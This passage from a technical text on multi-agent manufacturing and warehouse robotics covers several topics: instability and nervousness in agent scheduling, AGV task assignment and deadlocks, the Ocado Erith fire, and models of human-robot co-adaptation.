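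For simplicity, suppose each order agent compares when the two machines would finish all their work, including its own order. An agent with an order booked at A finds that A would finish in 40 minutes if the order stays, and B in 35 if it moves. Ideally one order would move, and both machines would then finish in 35 minutes. But if all six agents explore before any of them has changed its booking, they all get the same answer and move. B's forecast rises to 60 minutes and A's falls to 10, because only the repair is left there. In the next round, every order at B gets a forecast of 60 minutes for staying and 15 for moving, so all twelve book A, whose forecast rises to 70 minutes. If nothing else changes, the twelve orders keep switching machines together.

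Each agent's arithmetic is correct. The trouble comes from the agents acting at the same time on information that the others' actions are about to make obsolete. If they had taken turns and seen each new booking immediately, the first would have moved and the second would have stayed. Parunak points out more generally that no agent can predict the effect of its actions on a shared environment, because the effect also depends on what the other agents do.

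Holvoet and Valckenaers warn of this "avalanche" of orders shifting to other machines after a short breakdown, and they propose two remedies. The first is a threshold: an order changes its route only if the expected gain is large enough. With a threshold of 10 minutes, no agent in the example moves, and the last order is finished after 40 minutes instead of 35. The second is to have an agent that finds a better route take it only with a certain probability, so that a few agents move first and the others can see the result before they decide. If each of the six agents moves with a probability of one in six, exactly one moves in about 40 per cent of cases and none moves in about 33 per cent. In the remaining cases, about 26 per cent, two or more move and overshoot the balance, though usually by much less than before.

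### The delayed-choice model

How much delay can such a group of agents tolerate? Tad Hogg and Bernardo Huberman studied this question for computer programs that compete for shared resources. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, set out the model in its simplest form, with many agents and two resources. Let f be the share of agents that use the first resource. Each agent reviews its choice at random moments, on average a times per minute, and picks whichever resource looks better. Its information is T minutes old. The share then changes according to

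f'(t) = −a [f(t) − ρ(f(t − T))]

where f'(t) is the rate of change of f, and ρ is the probability that a reviewing agent prefers the first resource. If the resource gets worse as it fills up, ρ falls as f rises. Agents judge the payoffs with some error, so ρ falls gradually instead of dropping from one to zero at a single point.

The share is in balance when f equals ρ(f). Let x be the distance from this balance. For small distances, ρ is close to a straight line with slope −b, and the equation becomes

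x'(t) = −a x(t) − a b x(t − T)

The number b measures how strongly agents react. With b = 2, if the first resource's share of users was one percentage point above balance T minutes ago, the proportion of reviewing agents that choose it now is two percentage points lower than at balance.

Without delay, any imbalance dies away. As the delay grows, the share begins to swing around the balance, and at some critical delay the swings no longer shrink. To find that delay, insert a steady swing x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω is its speed in radians per minute:

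−ω sin(ωt) = −a cos(ωt) − a b cos(ωt − ωT)

The last cosine equals cos(ωt) cos(ωT) + sin(ωt) sin(ωT). The two sides can agree at every moment only if the terms with cos(ωt) match and the terms with sin(ωt) match. This gives two conditions:

cos(ωT) = −1/b

ω = a b sin(ωT)

From the first condition, sin(ωT) is √(1 − 1/b²), so ω = a √(b² − 1). The first condition also gives ωT = arccos(−1/b), and dividing by ω gives the critical delay:

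T_crit = arccos(−1/b) / (a √(b² − 1))

If b is 1 or less, no steady swing satisfies both conditions, and the balance is stable however long the delay. If b is above 1, a delay longer than T_crit makes it unstable. With one review per minute (a = 1) and b = 2, arccos(−1/2) is about 2.09 and √3 is about 1.73, so the critical delay is about 1.2 minutes. At that delay, a full swing takes about 3.6 minutes.

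This happens because agents keep correcting an imbalance after it has gone. Suppose too many orders are at A. Orders leave until A has the right number, but with a delay of two minutes, agents still see A as overcrowded and avoid it for another two minutes. By the time they learn that A has become too empty, they have a larger imbalance to correct in the other direction. If the delay is short, they stop soon enough for each swing to be smaller than the last.

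The formula applies only near the balance. It gives the point at which small swings start to grow. They cannot grow for ever, because a share has to stay between 0 and 100 per cent, so they may turn into a regular oscillation or into chaos in the mathematical sense.

### Chaos and different kinds of agent

In Youssefmir and Huberman's main example, agents review their choice once per time unit, using information that is at least 5 time units old. With the example's payoffs and errors, b is about 3.4, and the formula gives a critical delay of about 0.6. As the formula predicts, the system is unstable at first, and the share of agents at each resource moves chaotically.

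The cure for this oscillation comes from *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1991). Agents can choose between methods that use information of different ages, and they move towards the methods that earn more. In the example, 100 methods have delays from 5 to 45 time units, and 99 per cent of the agents start with the freshest information. After a period of oscillation, the agents have spread across different delays and the share of agents using each resource becomes steady.

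When every agent uses information of the same age, they all leave a crowded resource together and all return together. Giving some agents older information helps because some then leave while others arrive, and their movements partly cancel out. Differences in agents' preferences can also help. In another simulation by Youssefmir and Huberman, all the information was 10 time units old, but the agents could adopt different degrees of bias towards one resource or the other, and the share again settled.

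The settling described above comes from equations for a very large number of agents, but when Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents, long quiet periods alternated with sudden bursts of oscillation. Many mixtures of methods produce the same balance, and while the system is balanced, nothing keeps the agents in one particular mixture. Individual agents keep switching methods, so the mixture drifts at random until it no longer stabilises the system. The oscillation then returns, some methods again earn more than others, and the rewards restore a stable mixture.

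The agents' own random choices cause the bursts, even without a breakdown or rush order. A factory manager who watched only the quiet period could easily miss this and conclude that the problem was solved. Youssefmir and Huberman also tested 2,000 agents that switched between three methods at two different rates. When agents switched more often, bursts were more frequent but ended sooner.

The reward scheme is hard to apply directly to orders because an order may leave the factory before it learns which method works best. Another agent would have to store what the orders learn. Designers could also give different orders different delays or thresholds, although a fixed mix may fail when conditions change.

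Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues (2004) extended the model to more agents and resources in *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments* and proposed two other remedies. One is an exponential filter, a running average that gives recent values the most weight, so that an agent reacts less to brief changes. The other averages the payoffs of the shared resources. Both gave a stable response in their calculations. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005) tried selective misinformation against the same kind of oscillation in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*. Misinformation would be awkward in the Leuven design, because the forecasts that steer the orders also help machines and transport prepare for those orders.

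### Nervousness

Production planners have long used the word "nervousness" for plans that change too often. In *A Nervousness Regulator Framework for Dynamic Hybrid Control Architectures*, Jimenez, Bekrar and colleagues (2016) trace the term to material requirements planning, software that works out from a master schedule which parts a factory needs and when. Planners called such a system nervous when its detailed plans changed although the master schedule had barely changed. For factory agents, the paper defines nervousness as erratic changes of decisions or intentions that leave the system too little time to settle.

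They credit Hadeli and colleagues, who studied the problem in the Leuven design in 2005, with a preventive mechanism. An agent may change its intention only if it expects a large enough improvement, and chance also decides whether the change goes ahead. These are the two remedies from the grinding example.

Jimenez and colleagues also used chance, but for a different kind of decision. They simulated an assembly cell in Valenciennes, France, with seven workstations and seven jobs. A central scheduler fixed the order in which the jobs started. Each job then followed one of two rules: go to the first available machine, or consider both the availability and the distance of the machines. This gave 2⁷, or 128, possible combinations of rules. Every 20 time units, a supervising program could switch to a different combination, depending on how many jobs were heading for the same machine. The program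 drew a random number between 0 and 1 and blocked the switch if the number was above 0.9.

The seven jobs took 607 time units with a fixed combination. Free switching cut this to an average of 509.40 over 30 runs, and the regulator cut it by a further 7 per cent, to 473.76.

This is rather weak evidence for the regulator. A limit of 0.9 blocks only about one switch in ten, or two or three in a run of this length, and the difference was only just significant at the 5 per cent level. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that they neither showed that constant switching causes nervousness nor confirmed that the jobs changed their intentions less often with the regulator. The shorter production time could have another cause, for example that some combinations work better if they stay in force longer.

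### ADACOR and a feedback controller

ADACOR, a holonic design developed in Portugal, limits changes by switching between two forms of organisation. Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues describe its four kinds of agent in *Structural Self-organized Holonic Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*. Product and task agents are responsible for what the factory makes, operational agents represent the resources, and supervisor agents coordinate groups of operational agents. In normal conditions, the supervisors optimise the work of their groups. After a disturbance, the lower-level agents take over and respond directly. The hierarchy returns once they have dealt with the disturbance.

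The successor, ADACOR2, removes the restriction to two forms. Agents can change their own behaviour, join other groups or, where machines are movable, propose a new layout. This creates many more opportunities for nervousness, so every proposed change has to pass a stabiliser inside the agent. The stabiliser can block a change if the agent has changed too often recently, its behaviour looks chaotic or other agents are changing at the same time.

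Designers usually stabilise such agents by limiting the number of changes in a given period or by allowing changes only at fixed intervals. Barbosa and colleagues instead adapted the PID controller from conventional engineering. Such a controller measures the gap between a desired value and the actual one, and combines responses to the present gap (proportional, P), the gap accumulated over time (integral, I) and the speed at which the gap is changing (derivative, D). In ADACOR2, the controller limits how fast an agent responds and how far it may depart from the best known plan. Jimenez and colleagues point out that the main difference from the Leuven remedy is that the threshold varies with how nervous the system is. Agents could then take small improvements in quiet periods but would be held back more when many plans were changing.

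In principle, this is better than a fixed threshold guessed beforehand. But the controller is a feedback loop, and if it measures nervousness late, it may restrain the agents after the disturbance has passed and release them just as the next one begins.

Barbosa and colleagues tested ADACOR2 in a simulated version of the Valenciennes cell with movable machines. A second, larger batch of orders arrived after two minutes and triggered a new layout. Total production time was 1,112 seconds, compared with 1,147.5 for a fixed layout, and the average time per order was 646.2 seconds, compared with 725.2. Reorganising once was worthwhile in this test, but the test did not compare agents with and without the stabiliser, so it does not show how well the stabiliser works. Barbosa and colleagues again validated the approach with two simulated cases in a later paper, *Dynamic self-organization in holonic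 multi-agent manufacturing systems* (2015).

### Calm and responsiveness

In the delayed-choice model, agents that act less often are steadier but respond more slowly to real breakdowns. If agents act on only one review in five, a falls from 1 to 0.2 per minute, and with b = 2 the critical delay rises from 1.2 to 6 minutes. But after a breakdown, an agent takes five minutes on average to act instead of one.

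Halving the delay makes the balance more stable without slowing anyone down, as long as the agents don't also reconsider their plans more often. In the Leuven design, this would mean sending out ants more often, which would require more messages. For a given b, stability depends only on the product of a and T, which must stay below about 1.2 when b is 2. If every report from an ant also prompts the order agent to review its route, doubling the frequency halves T but doubles a, so the product is unchanged and the balance is no more stable.

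A threshold suppresses reactions to small differences and leaves reactions to large ones unchanged. This suits short stoppages, but it would not protect the grinding machines from a 30-minute fault. Moving from A to B would then appear to save 25 minutes, well above the 10-minute threshold, and all six orders would move at once. Combining a threshold with random choice therefore seems safer than using a threshold alone.

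How much a factory should give up to keep its plans stable also depends on the process. Van Brussel and Valckenaers describe a group of heat-treatment plants in which a full furnace costs almost the same to run as a partly filled one. If an order leaves a planned batch, each remaining part costs more to treat, so a small gain for one order can be a loss for the plant. Identical grinding machines with short queues can handle more changes.

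A central schedule may be the better choice for a factory that rarely has disturbances. According to *Self-organized Holonic Manufacturing Systems Combining Adaptation and Performance Optimization*, holonic systems handle unexpected events better than centralised ones but optimise less well when nothing goes wrong. PROSA's staff agents and ADACOR's supervisors are both attempts to keep some of the optimisation that central control provides.

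All the evidence on nervousness and its remedies described here comes from calculations or simulations. The Leuven group did test booking on real robotic wheelchairs that had to cross a narrow corridor from opposite ends. Without coordination, two wheelchairs entered almost together and ended up in a livelock. When the corridor's agent allocated time slots, one waited outside until the other had passed. The test is good evidence that booking can work on physical robots, but two wheelchairs are too few to produce an avalanche of changed plans.

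Engineers could measure the model's quantities in a working plant by recording how often orders reconsider their routes, how long a change takes to reach the forecasts, and how many orders switch when the forecasts differ by a given amount. They could then use the formula as a rough warning of instability. It could not replace a trial, because it assumes two resources and identical agents, and it leaves out the advance bookings that are central to the Leuven design.

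## Traffic among mobile robots in warehouses and plants

The Leuven order agents booked time at machines, but the vehicles that carry parts between machines also compete for floor space. If two vehicles claim the same space, they can collide or block an aisle. Between 2004 and 2007, researchers at KU Leuven and engineers at Egemin, a maker of automated guided vehicles (AGVs), developed software that lets the vehicles divide work and space among themselves. AGVs are driverless, battery-powered trucks that carry loads along fixed paths.

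Originally, a central server assigned every load and directed every vehicle. Weyns, Holvoet and colleagues (2008), in *Decentralized Control of Automatic Guided Vehicles*, describe this arrangement as reliable and predictable, with errors that were easy to diagnose. But customers increasingly wanted vehicles that could adapt, for example by switching to a more suitable load on the way or leaving for maintenance without disrupting the others. The team therefore gave each vehicle and each transport order its own software agent.

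### Reassigning a load on the way

An empty vehicle first has to drive to its load, and the situation may change before it arrives. Weyns, Boucké and Holvoet tested two remedies for this problem in *A Field-Based Versus a Protocol-Based Approach for Adaptive Task Assignment*. They see the same weakness in the DaimlerChrysler auction, where a workpiece could not reconsider its choice of machine if that machine broke down or a better one became free.

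DynCNET is a contract net in which the transport's agent is the manager and free vehicles bid. The winning vehicle sets off at once, but either side can still switch until the vehicle starts to pick up the load and its agent reports this. Suppose vehicle G is 70 metres from a load. At 0.7 metres per second, the average speed in the tests, it needs 100 seconds to get there. After 30 seconds, vehicle E drops its own load 14 metres from the same pick-up point. E can be there in 20 seconds and G in 70, so the transport's agent switches to E and saves 50 seconds.

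The cancellation may reach G after G has begun to lift the load. DynCNET therefore requires G's agent to confirm the cancellation before the transport's agent can appoint E. If G has already started, its agent refuses the cancellation and G keeps the job.

The other remedy, FiTA (field-based task assignment), uses computed signals called fields instead of bids and awards. Each waiting load emits a field that attracts idle vehicles, and each vehicle emits a field that repels other vehicles. The attraction increases with the load's priority and decreases with the length of the route to it. At each junction, a vehicle's agent combines the fields and chooses the most attractive direction. If vehicle B is closer to a load than vehicle A, B's repulsion can steer A towards another load, although no agent has assigned either load. The division of work emerges from these movements, and a load's assignment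 becomes final only when a vehicle picks it up.

For the comparison, Weyns and colleagues simulated 14 vehicles on the map of a fish-processing centre on the German island of Rügen. Each run covered roughly four hours, so at 140 new transports per hour, about 560 would have arrived. The numbers of finished transports are averages over 30 runs.

| Method | Transports finished | Share of about 560 |
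|---|---|---|
| Contract net without reassignment | 380 | 68% |
| DynCNET | 467 | 83% |
| FiTA | 515 | 92% |

With the ordinary contract net, the fleet fell steadily further behind. Both remedies needed about twice as many messages per transport. In another test, 45 loads arrived at once, as if from a truck, and the ordinary contract net took about 2.5 times as long as the remedies to deliver them.

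DynCNET's agents changed an assignment 414 times per run on average, or almost nine times for every ten finished transports. Despite these frequent changes, the fleet carried 23 per cent more than with fixed assignments. A fleet loses little by reassigning a vehicle that is still empty and close to the new load.

But Weyns and colleagues also warn of a possible livelock, in which a transport passes back and forth between vehicles without any of them picking it up. To prevent this, they let a transport's agent search up to a tenth of the map for vehicles but a vehicle's agent search an area only a quarter as large, so vehicles abandoned a load only for another one nearby. They also made vehicles on their way to a load send updates five times as often. These tuned settings worked in the tests, but they may not work at other sites, and there is no proof that DynCNET always settles on an assignment.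 *Architectural Design of a Situated Multiagent System for AGV Control*, by Weyns and Holvoet, gives the two search areas the other way round, so an engineer could not simply copy them.

FiTA carried the most loads and tolerated lost messages better. Even with a fifth of its messages lost, it outperformed an ordinary contract net that lost none. Real vehicle systems typically lose 1 or 2 per cent, and a single lost message can halt a DynCNET negotiation. Egemin's engineers still preferred DynCNET, because they could reason about how its agents assigned tasks. This preference is the project's main published evidence about trust in emergent behaviour, but it shows little about what Egemin's customers would have accepted.

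The change would also have required different skills at Egemin. Its layout engineers wrote rules for particular places, such as where a vehicle should wait after dropping a load, whereas a negotiation protocol needs tuning for each project.

### Claiming floor space

The vehicles also negotiate for space. Each one reserves a stretch of its path before driving onto it:

1. The vehicle marks the area its body will occupy along the stretch and sends the marking to all vehicles close enough to collide with it.
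2. Each of these vehicles compares the marking with its own. If they do not overlap, it allows the request. If they overlap and it has already locked its own area, it forbids the request. If it has not, the vehicle with the higher priority wins.
3. If all the others allow the request, the vehicle locks the area and drives on. Otherwise it waits for a random time and asks again, or it chooses another route.

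This locking prevents collisions as long as every vehicle nearby takes part and stays within the area it has marked, but it doesn't prevent deadlock. When two vehicles meet head-on in a narrow aisle, each has locked the space it stands on and needs the other's, so every request fails. Egemin's vehicles therefore followed extra rules, such as locking a two-way path to its end before entering it. Weyns and Holvoet acknowledge that these rules do not prevent every deadlock. A vehicle that detects one has to contact the others involved and resolve it with them.

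They also deadlocked vehicles on purpose to measure the load on the wireless network. The vehicles stood still while their software repeatedly restarted the negotiation, which produced a peak in network traffic. An alarm that only checked whether the vehicles were exchanging messages would have missed this deadlock.

*Engineering hierarchical complex systems* (Morvan, Dupont and colleagues, 2012) describes how a group of vehicles that follow fields can also become trapped at a point where every direction looks worse than staying put. FiTA reduces this danger by measuring distance along the path, so that a load behind a wall does not draw a vehicle into a dead end, and by choosing at random between equally attractive directions. According to Morvan and colleagues, self-organised routing of this kind can make deadlocks rarer but cannot eliminate them. Their design adds a higher level of control,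 which detects a deadlock and changes the vehicles' signals until they can move again.

### Two robots in a corridor

Multi-agent path finding is the mathematical version of this traffic problem. A graph represents the floor: its vertices are the places where a robot can stand, and its edges join places that are one move apart. Time advances in equal steps, and in each step a robot either waits or moves along one edge. Let p_i(t) be the place of robot i at step t. Two kinds of conflict are forbidden for any two robots i and j:

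- A vertex conflict, in which both robots are at the same place: p_i(t) = p_j(t).
- A swap conflict, in which they exchange places and would have to pass through each other: p_i(t+1) = p_j(t) and p_j(t+1) = p_i(t).

A solution takes every robot from its start to its goal without either conflict. Planners usually try to minimise either the time at which the last robot arrives or the total travel time of all robots.

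Suppose a corridor has five places in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and a small bay beside place 3. Robot R must go from 1 to 5, and robot S from 5 to 1. Each robot moves towards its goal if the next place is free and otherwise waits. After one step, R is at 2 and S is at 4. Both now need place 3, and a tie-break gives it to R. Each robot then needs the place the other occupies. Moving would cause a swap conflict, so both wait for ever in a deadlock, even though the bay is right next to R.

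Now suppose the corridor has two lanes and no bay, and the robots meet head-on in the left lane. Each follows a rule to change lanes when another robot blocks its way. Both move to the right lane, where they still block each other, and then both move back to the left. This livelock continues for as long as they change lanes at the same time.

A random choice breaks the symmetry. If each blocked robot changes lanes with a probability of one half, there is a 50% chance at each step that only one of them moves, which lets them pass. The chance that they still block each other after ten steps is 1 in 1,024. The random waiting time in Egemin's protocol can help similarly when two vehicles keep making requests at the same moment. But randomness would not free R and S from the single-lane corridor unless their rules also allowed one of them to use the bay.

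### Why more robots can carry less

Adding robots to an almost empty floor increases throughput, the number of deliveries in a given time. Beyond some number, the robots get in each other's way so much that throughput falls.

A one-way loop with 20 places is enough to simulate this. In each step, a robot moves forward if the place ahead was empty at the start of the step, and it makes one delivery per lap. Once the initial queues have settled, the results are:

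| Robots on the loop | Robots that move in each step | Deliveries per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 |
| 19 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

With up to ten robots, every robot can have an empty place in front of it. With more than ten, there are fewer empty places than robots, and each empty place lets only one robot move per step. The extra robots work perfectly, but they take up space the others need. A manager who responds to late deliveries by adding robots would then make the delays worse.

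A real floor has crossings, pick-up points and two-way aisles, so the best number of robots for it has to be found by simulation or trial of that floor. Weyns and colleagues always used 14 vehicles in their comparison, so it does not show whether a fifteenth would have helped. Their network measurements show that interaction can grow faster than the number of vehicles. Going from three vehicles to five doubled network use on average, because the vehicles had to coordinate more often to avoid collisions.

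### The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots run on a grid above stacks of grocery crates. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to a collision of three robots on the grid.

About 800 employees left the building, and nobody was hurt. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), the call came at 12:42, 15 fire engines and about 100 firefighters attended, and they had the fire under control by 02:17. The site handled up to 150,000 orders a week, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*, and The Grocer reported that Ocado cancelled thousands of orders or diverted them to other sites. The fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid. Ocado resumed operations at the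 site on 18 July but expected to spend the following weeks restoring normal service.

Accounts of the cause became more definite over time. Ocado at first said only that a collision "appears" to have caused the incident, according to Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse*. Some early reports mentioned two robots instead of three, and Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) noted that the fire brigade still considered the cause unclear. By 26 July, Ocado was saying without qualification that the collision was the cause.

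Ocado credited its fire protection with containing the damage. It had introduced many of these measures after a safety review in 2019, the year it lost its Andover warehouse to a fire that followed an electrical fault. In its statement on Erith, Ocado mentioned no change to the robots or their software after the collision, and did not explain why the robots collided or how the impact started a fire. A robot may have failed to brake, lost contact with its control system or received the wrong route.

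Bateman (2021), in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, called the fire an unfortunate side-effect of the company's focus on automation. Even if that is fair, the collision was emergent behaviour only if the robots worked as specified and collided because of how their actions combined, for instance because two valid route changes arrived in an unexpected order. If one robot had a broken brake, the collision was an ordinary fault, even though it involved three robots. An investigator could tell these cases apart from a record of each robot's commands and positions, but Ocado's statement contains no such details.

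The published evidence therefore supports only the more modest description of a fault with wide consequences. Because the robots shared one grid in one building, a fire in a small part of it stopped them all.

### One planner for the whole fleet

A central planner can avoid deadlocks by planning all routes together. In *Decentral task allocation for industrial AGV-systems with resource constraints*, De Ryck, Pissoort and colleagues (2021) observed that almost all AGV systems from global manufacturers still used some form of central control, despite a trend away from it.

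For the single-lane corridor, a planner could find this solution:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 | bay | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| S | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Robot S waits for one step, and robot R takes two extra steps to detour through the bay. Each robot would have needed four steps if it had been alone in the corridor.

Larger fleets are harder to plan because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten robots can stand on 100 places in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways. Finding the plan with the earliest finish is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A common shortcut is to plan one robot at a time, fitting each route around those already chosen.

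This shortcut fails in the corridor. If the planner first sends R straight to place 5, R reaches place 3 at step 2, before S can enter the bay. R then needs places 4 and 5, and S has nowhere to go. Planning S first fails in the same way, although there are routes that would get both robots through. Central control therefore prevents deadlock only if the planning method can find such routes or keeps robots out of the corridor when it can't.

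A central planner could also keep the loop moving with robots on all 20 places. If they all advance at the same instant, each enters the place that the robot ahead is leaving, so no vertex or swap conflict occurs. But this works only with perfect timing, because a robot that starts late blocks the one behind it.

Planners can also benefit from forecasts of how traffic will develop. In *DeepFleet* (2025), researchers at Amazon Robotics describe four foundation models, large models that can serve as a basis for several tasks, to support the coordination and planning of robot fleets. They trained the models on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon warehouses. Each model represents the traffic differently:

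- The robot-centric model looks at the neighbourhood of an individual robot.
- The robot-floor model relates the robots to the warehouse floor.
- The image-floor model treats the whole fleet as an image with several layers.
- The graph-floor model treats the warehouse as a network of spatial relationships and follows it over time.

The evaluation compared how well these designs made predictions. Two of them also made effective use of larger sets of warehouse data when scaled up. Better forecasts do not automatically lead to better routes. If a planner diverts robots around a predicted jam, the jam may never form, or a new one may form on the detour. Amazon could test whether the forecasts improve throughput by comparing similar warehouses with and without them.

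*Balancing Centralised Control with Vehicle Autonomy in AGV Systems* proposes a compromise between central planning and negotiation. It argues that more flexible fleets produce too much data for a central system to process in real time, but that industry does not readily accept autonomous agents. The system can therefore adjust how much the vehicles decide for themselves.

### A worker on the robots' floor

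Many fleets share their floor with people. In *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation*, van Duijkeren, Palmieri and colleagues (2023) consider mobile robots that work among people, manually driven vehicles and older AGVs. They expect such fleets to change with VDA5050, a standard for communication between vehicles and fleet control software. Its shared message format makes it easier to combine vehicles from different manufacturers, but pedestrians do not send messages or reserve space.

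When a worker steps in front of a vehicle, the vehicle has to stop at once, without waiting for a planner or a vote. Hazard analysis determines the necessary safety distance. The stopped vehicle is then an unplanned obstacle for the rest of the fleet.

If a worker holds up R for one step in the corridor, R is still at place 3 at step 3, when it should be in the bay. S then drives into R if it follows the timetable. If S waits for confirmation that R has entered the bay, both robots finish one step later and nothing else changes. A plan is therefore safer if it fixes the order in which robots pass a place but allows them to run late. But S and every robot behind it may have to wait as long as the worker stays.

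Weyns, Helleboogh and Holvoet (2008), in *How to Get Multi-Agent Systems Accepted in Industry?*, describe a similar test from their work on AGVs. A broken vehicle blocks a path, and the others have to notice, take another route if there is one, and keep working. A vehicle that has stopped for a worker is harder to deal with because it may start again at any moment. If the others divert immediately, they may all crowd into the same detour, like the orders that moved together to the second grinding machine. If they wait too long, the queue may block the detour as well.

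Closing an area so that someone can work there also leaves the same number of robots with less floor space. Suppose a closure shortens the 20-place loop to 14 places, and its ten robots can still reach all their delivery points. Only four places are now empty, so four robots move per step instead of ten. Although each lap is shorter, deliveries fall from 50 to about 29 per 100 steps. Removing three robots would restore deliveries to 50, because all seven remaining robots could move at every step.

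### Simulation, logs and runtime monitoring

Weyns and Holvoet conclude that the overall behaviour of a decentralised system is hard to guarantee, and that simulations are the main way to provide guarantees, though only to a certain extent. Monostori, Valckenaers and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperative Control in Production and Logistics*, also recommend simulation for systems of agents that are hard to analyse theoretically. They note that connecting stable subsystems can produce an unstable system.

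The Egemin team used simulation to compare three ways of assigning tasks under the same conditions, which would have been expensive with 14 real vehicles. But the simulator left out failed vehicles, blocked paths, battery charging and recalibration, all of which can disrupt traffic on a real floor. Averaging over 30 runs reduces the uncertainty from the random arrival of transports, but it can't show how these omitted events would affect the results.

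Simulation runs can miss rare events even when the simulator can produce them. Thirty runs of four hours amount to 120 hours of operation. If none had contained a deadlock, the true rate could still have been as high as one every 40 hours, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a plant that runs 80 hours a week would have two deadlocks a week.

A design review can reveal some of these gaps earlier. Three evaluators and nine stakeholders spent a day examining the Egemin design for a tobacco warehouse with 12 vehicles. They recorded several unknowns as risks: how hard DynCNET would be to tune, whether the network had enough capacity, and how much extra traffic handling deadlocks would cause. The team then measured network use with up to five vehicles, and Egemin's experts judged it acceptable for 12. If use had kept growing at the rate measured between three and five vehicles,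 12 vehicles would have needed slightly more than three times as much capacity as five.

Logs from a working floor include the breakdowns and blocked paths that a simulator may omit. But in a decentralised fleet, each vehicle records only its own part of the events, so engineers have to combine the logs. The Egemin team built a monitor that merged information from two vehicles into one picture of their positions and reserved areas. The accuracy of such a picture depends on the vehicles' clocks. At 0.7 metres per second, a clock error of half a second shifts a vehicle's recorded position by 35 centimetres, which could be enough to confuse the order in which two vehicles reached a crossing.

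Engineers can also use logs to check the simulator by feeding it a recorded day's transports and comparing the simulated queues with the real ones. Models trained on logs, like those in *DeepFleet*, depend less on a programmer's assumptions about how robots move. But they may be unreliable for a new layout or a much denser fleet, because the logs contain few or no similar situations.

A runtime monitor can catch problems that tests missed. To find a deadlock, it can look for a closed loop of waiting vehicles, like the loops of arrows in the DaimlerChrysler proof. To find a livelock, it could count how often a load is reassigned before a vehicle picks it up, or check whether a robot has moved closer to its goal in the last few minutes. The limit on either measure has to allow for ordinary detours but still trigger an alarm early enough for someone to react before a jam spreads.

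Recovery also becomes harder the longer the problem goes undetected. In the single-lane corridor, R only has to move into the bay for S to pass. In a busy aisle without a bay, the vehicles queuing behind one of the two would have to reverse first, starting with the last.

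## A worker and a robot adapting to each other

In a collaborative robot cell, a person and a robot share space while the robot is running. A mobile robot that meets a worker in an aisle can stop and wait, but waiting isn't enough in a cell, because the person and the robot are working on the same product. They may also learn each other's habits at the same time, which *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* calls co-adaptation.

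Malik and Brem (2020), in *Man, machine and work in a digital twin setup*, studied an assembly task at a Danish company. They note that even one person's behaviour is often hard to predict, and that connecting a person to another system can create new unpredictability. They recommend a digital twin, a virtual copy of the work cell in which engineers can try out changes before making them. This should work well for testing layouts and reach, but to reproduce how a worker and a robot adapt to each other, the copy also needs a model of how the worker makes choices and how the robot's behaviour affects those choices.

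### Settling who acts

Ajaykumar, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *FACT*, watched seven teams of one to four people build a bunk bed frame from plastic pipes. Nobody assigned roles. Teams of three or four tended to split into pairs, which broke up and re-formed. Some people asked for help in words, while others struggled visibly with a pipe until a teammate came over. No single leader planned the whole job, although in teams of two one person sometimes gave most of the instructions. This way of working was flexible but not always efficient, and partners sometimes misunderstood which piece the other wanted.

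A robot can use some of the same signals, moving its arm towards a bin to claim it or pausing to leave it to the worker. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) tested how people respond, including how safe and comfortable they feel, when a robot adapts its motion to the person next to it.

When both partners hold the same object, they can also negotiate through the forces they apply to it. In *Collaborating with a robot biases human spatial attention*, 30 people each sawed through a bar of soap with a humanoid robot. Each partner held one end of a steel wire, and they took turns pulling. The robot's arms were compliant, so the person's pull could move them, and the pair had to find a rhythm through the wire. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* describes robots that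 change their role during the task, helping more or less depending on how strongly the person seems to disagree with them or how much the person contributes.

Force is a fast but ambiguous signal. If a worker pulls on a panel that a robot is helping to carry, the worker may want to speed up or change direction, or may just be recovering from a stumble. The robot therefore needs some expectation of what the worker will do.

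### A noisy model of the worker's choice

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) describes a standard model of imperfect human choices, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. The probability of an action a is proportional to exp(b × V(a)), where V(a) is the action's value to the person and b measures how reliably the person picks the most valuable action. If b is zero, all actions are equally likely, and when b is large, the person almost always picks the best one.

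With two actions whose values differ by d, the probability of the better one is

P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

Suppose a worker can place the left or the right screw next, and the left one is better by 1. At b = 1, the worker places the left screw about 73 per cent of the time, and at b = 3 about 95 per cent.

The robot can also use the formula in reverse, to infer what the worker wants. Suppose the worker is at first equally likely to prefer left by 1 or right by 1. After seeing the worker reach left once, the robot is 95 per cent sure of a preference for left if it assumes b = 3, but only 73 per cent sure if it assumes b = 1. A robot that overestimates b will therefore be too sure of the worker's preference after a reach that may have been a mistake.

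Lerner proposes letting b vary with the situation. A worker might have b = 3 on a familiar product and b = 1 on the first day of a new one. The worker would then choose the worse option 27 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. A robot that still assumes b = 3 may start its own move too early in about one cycle in four.

Learning a varying b is difficult because b and the value appear only as a product, so a reliable worker with a slight preference makes the same choices as an erratic worker with a strong one. Lerner proposes observing several people who share a goal, then attributing what they have in common to the goal and their differences to the individuals. He recovered the right numbers from simulated agents in a simple grid world but did not run the planned experiments with human data.

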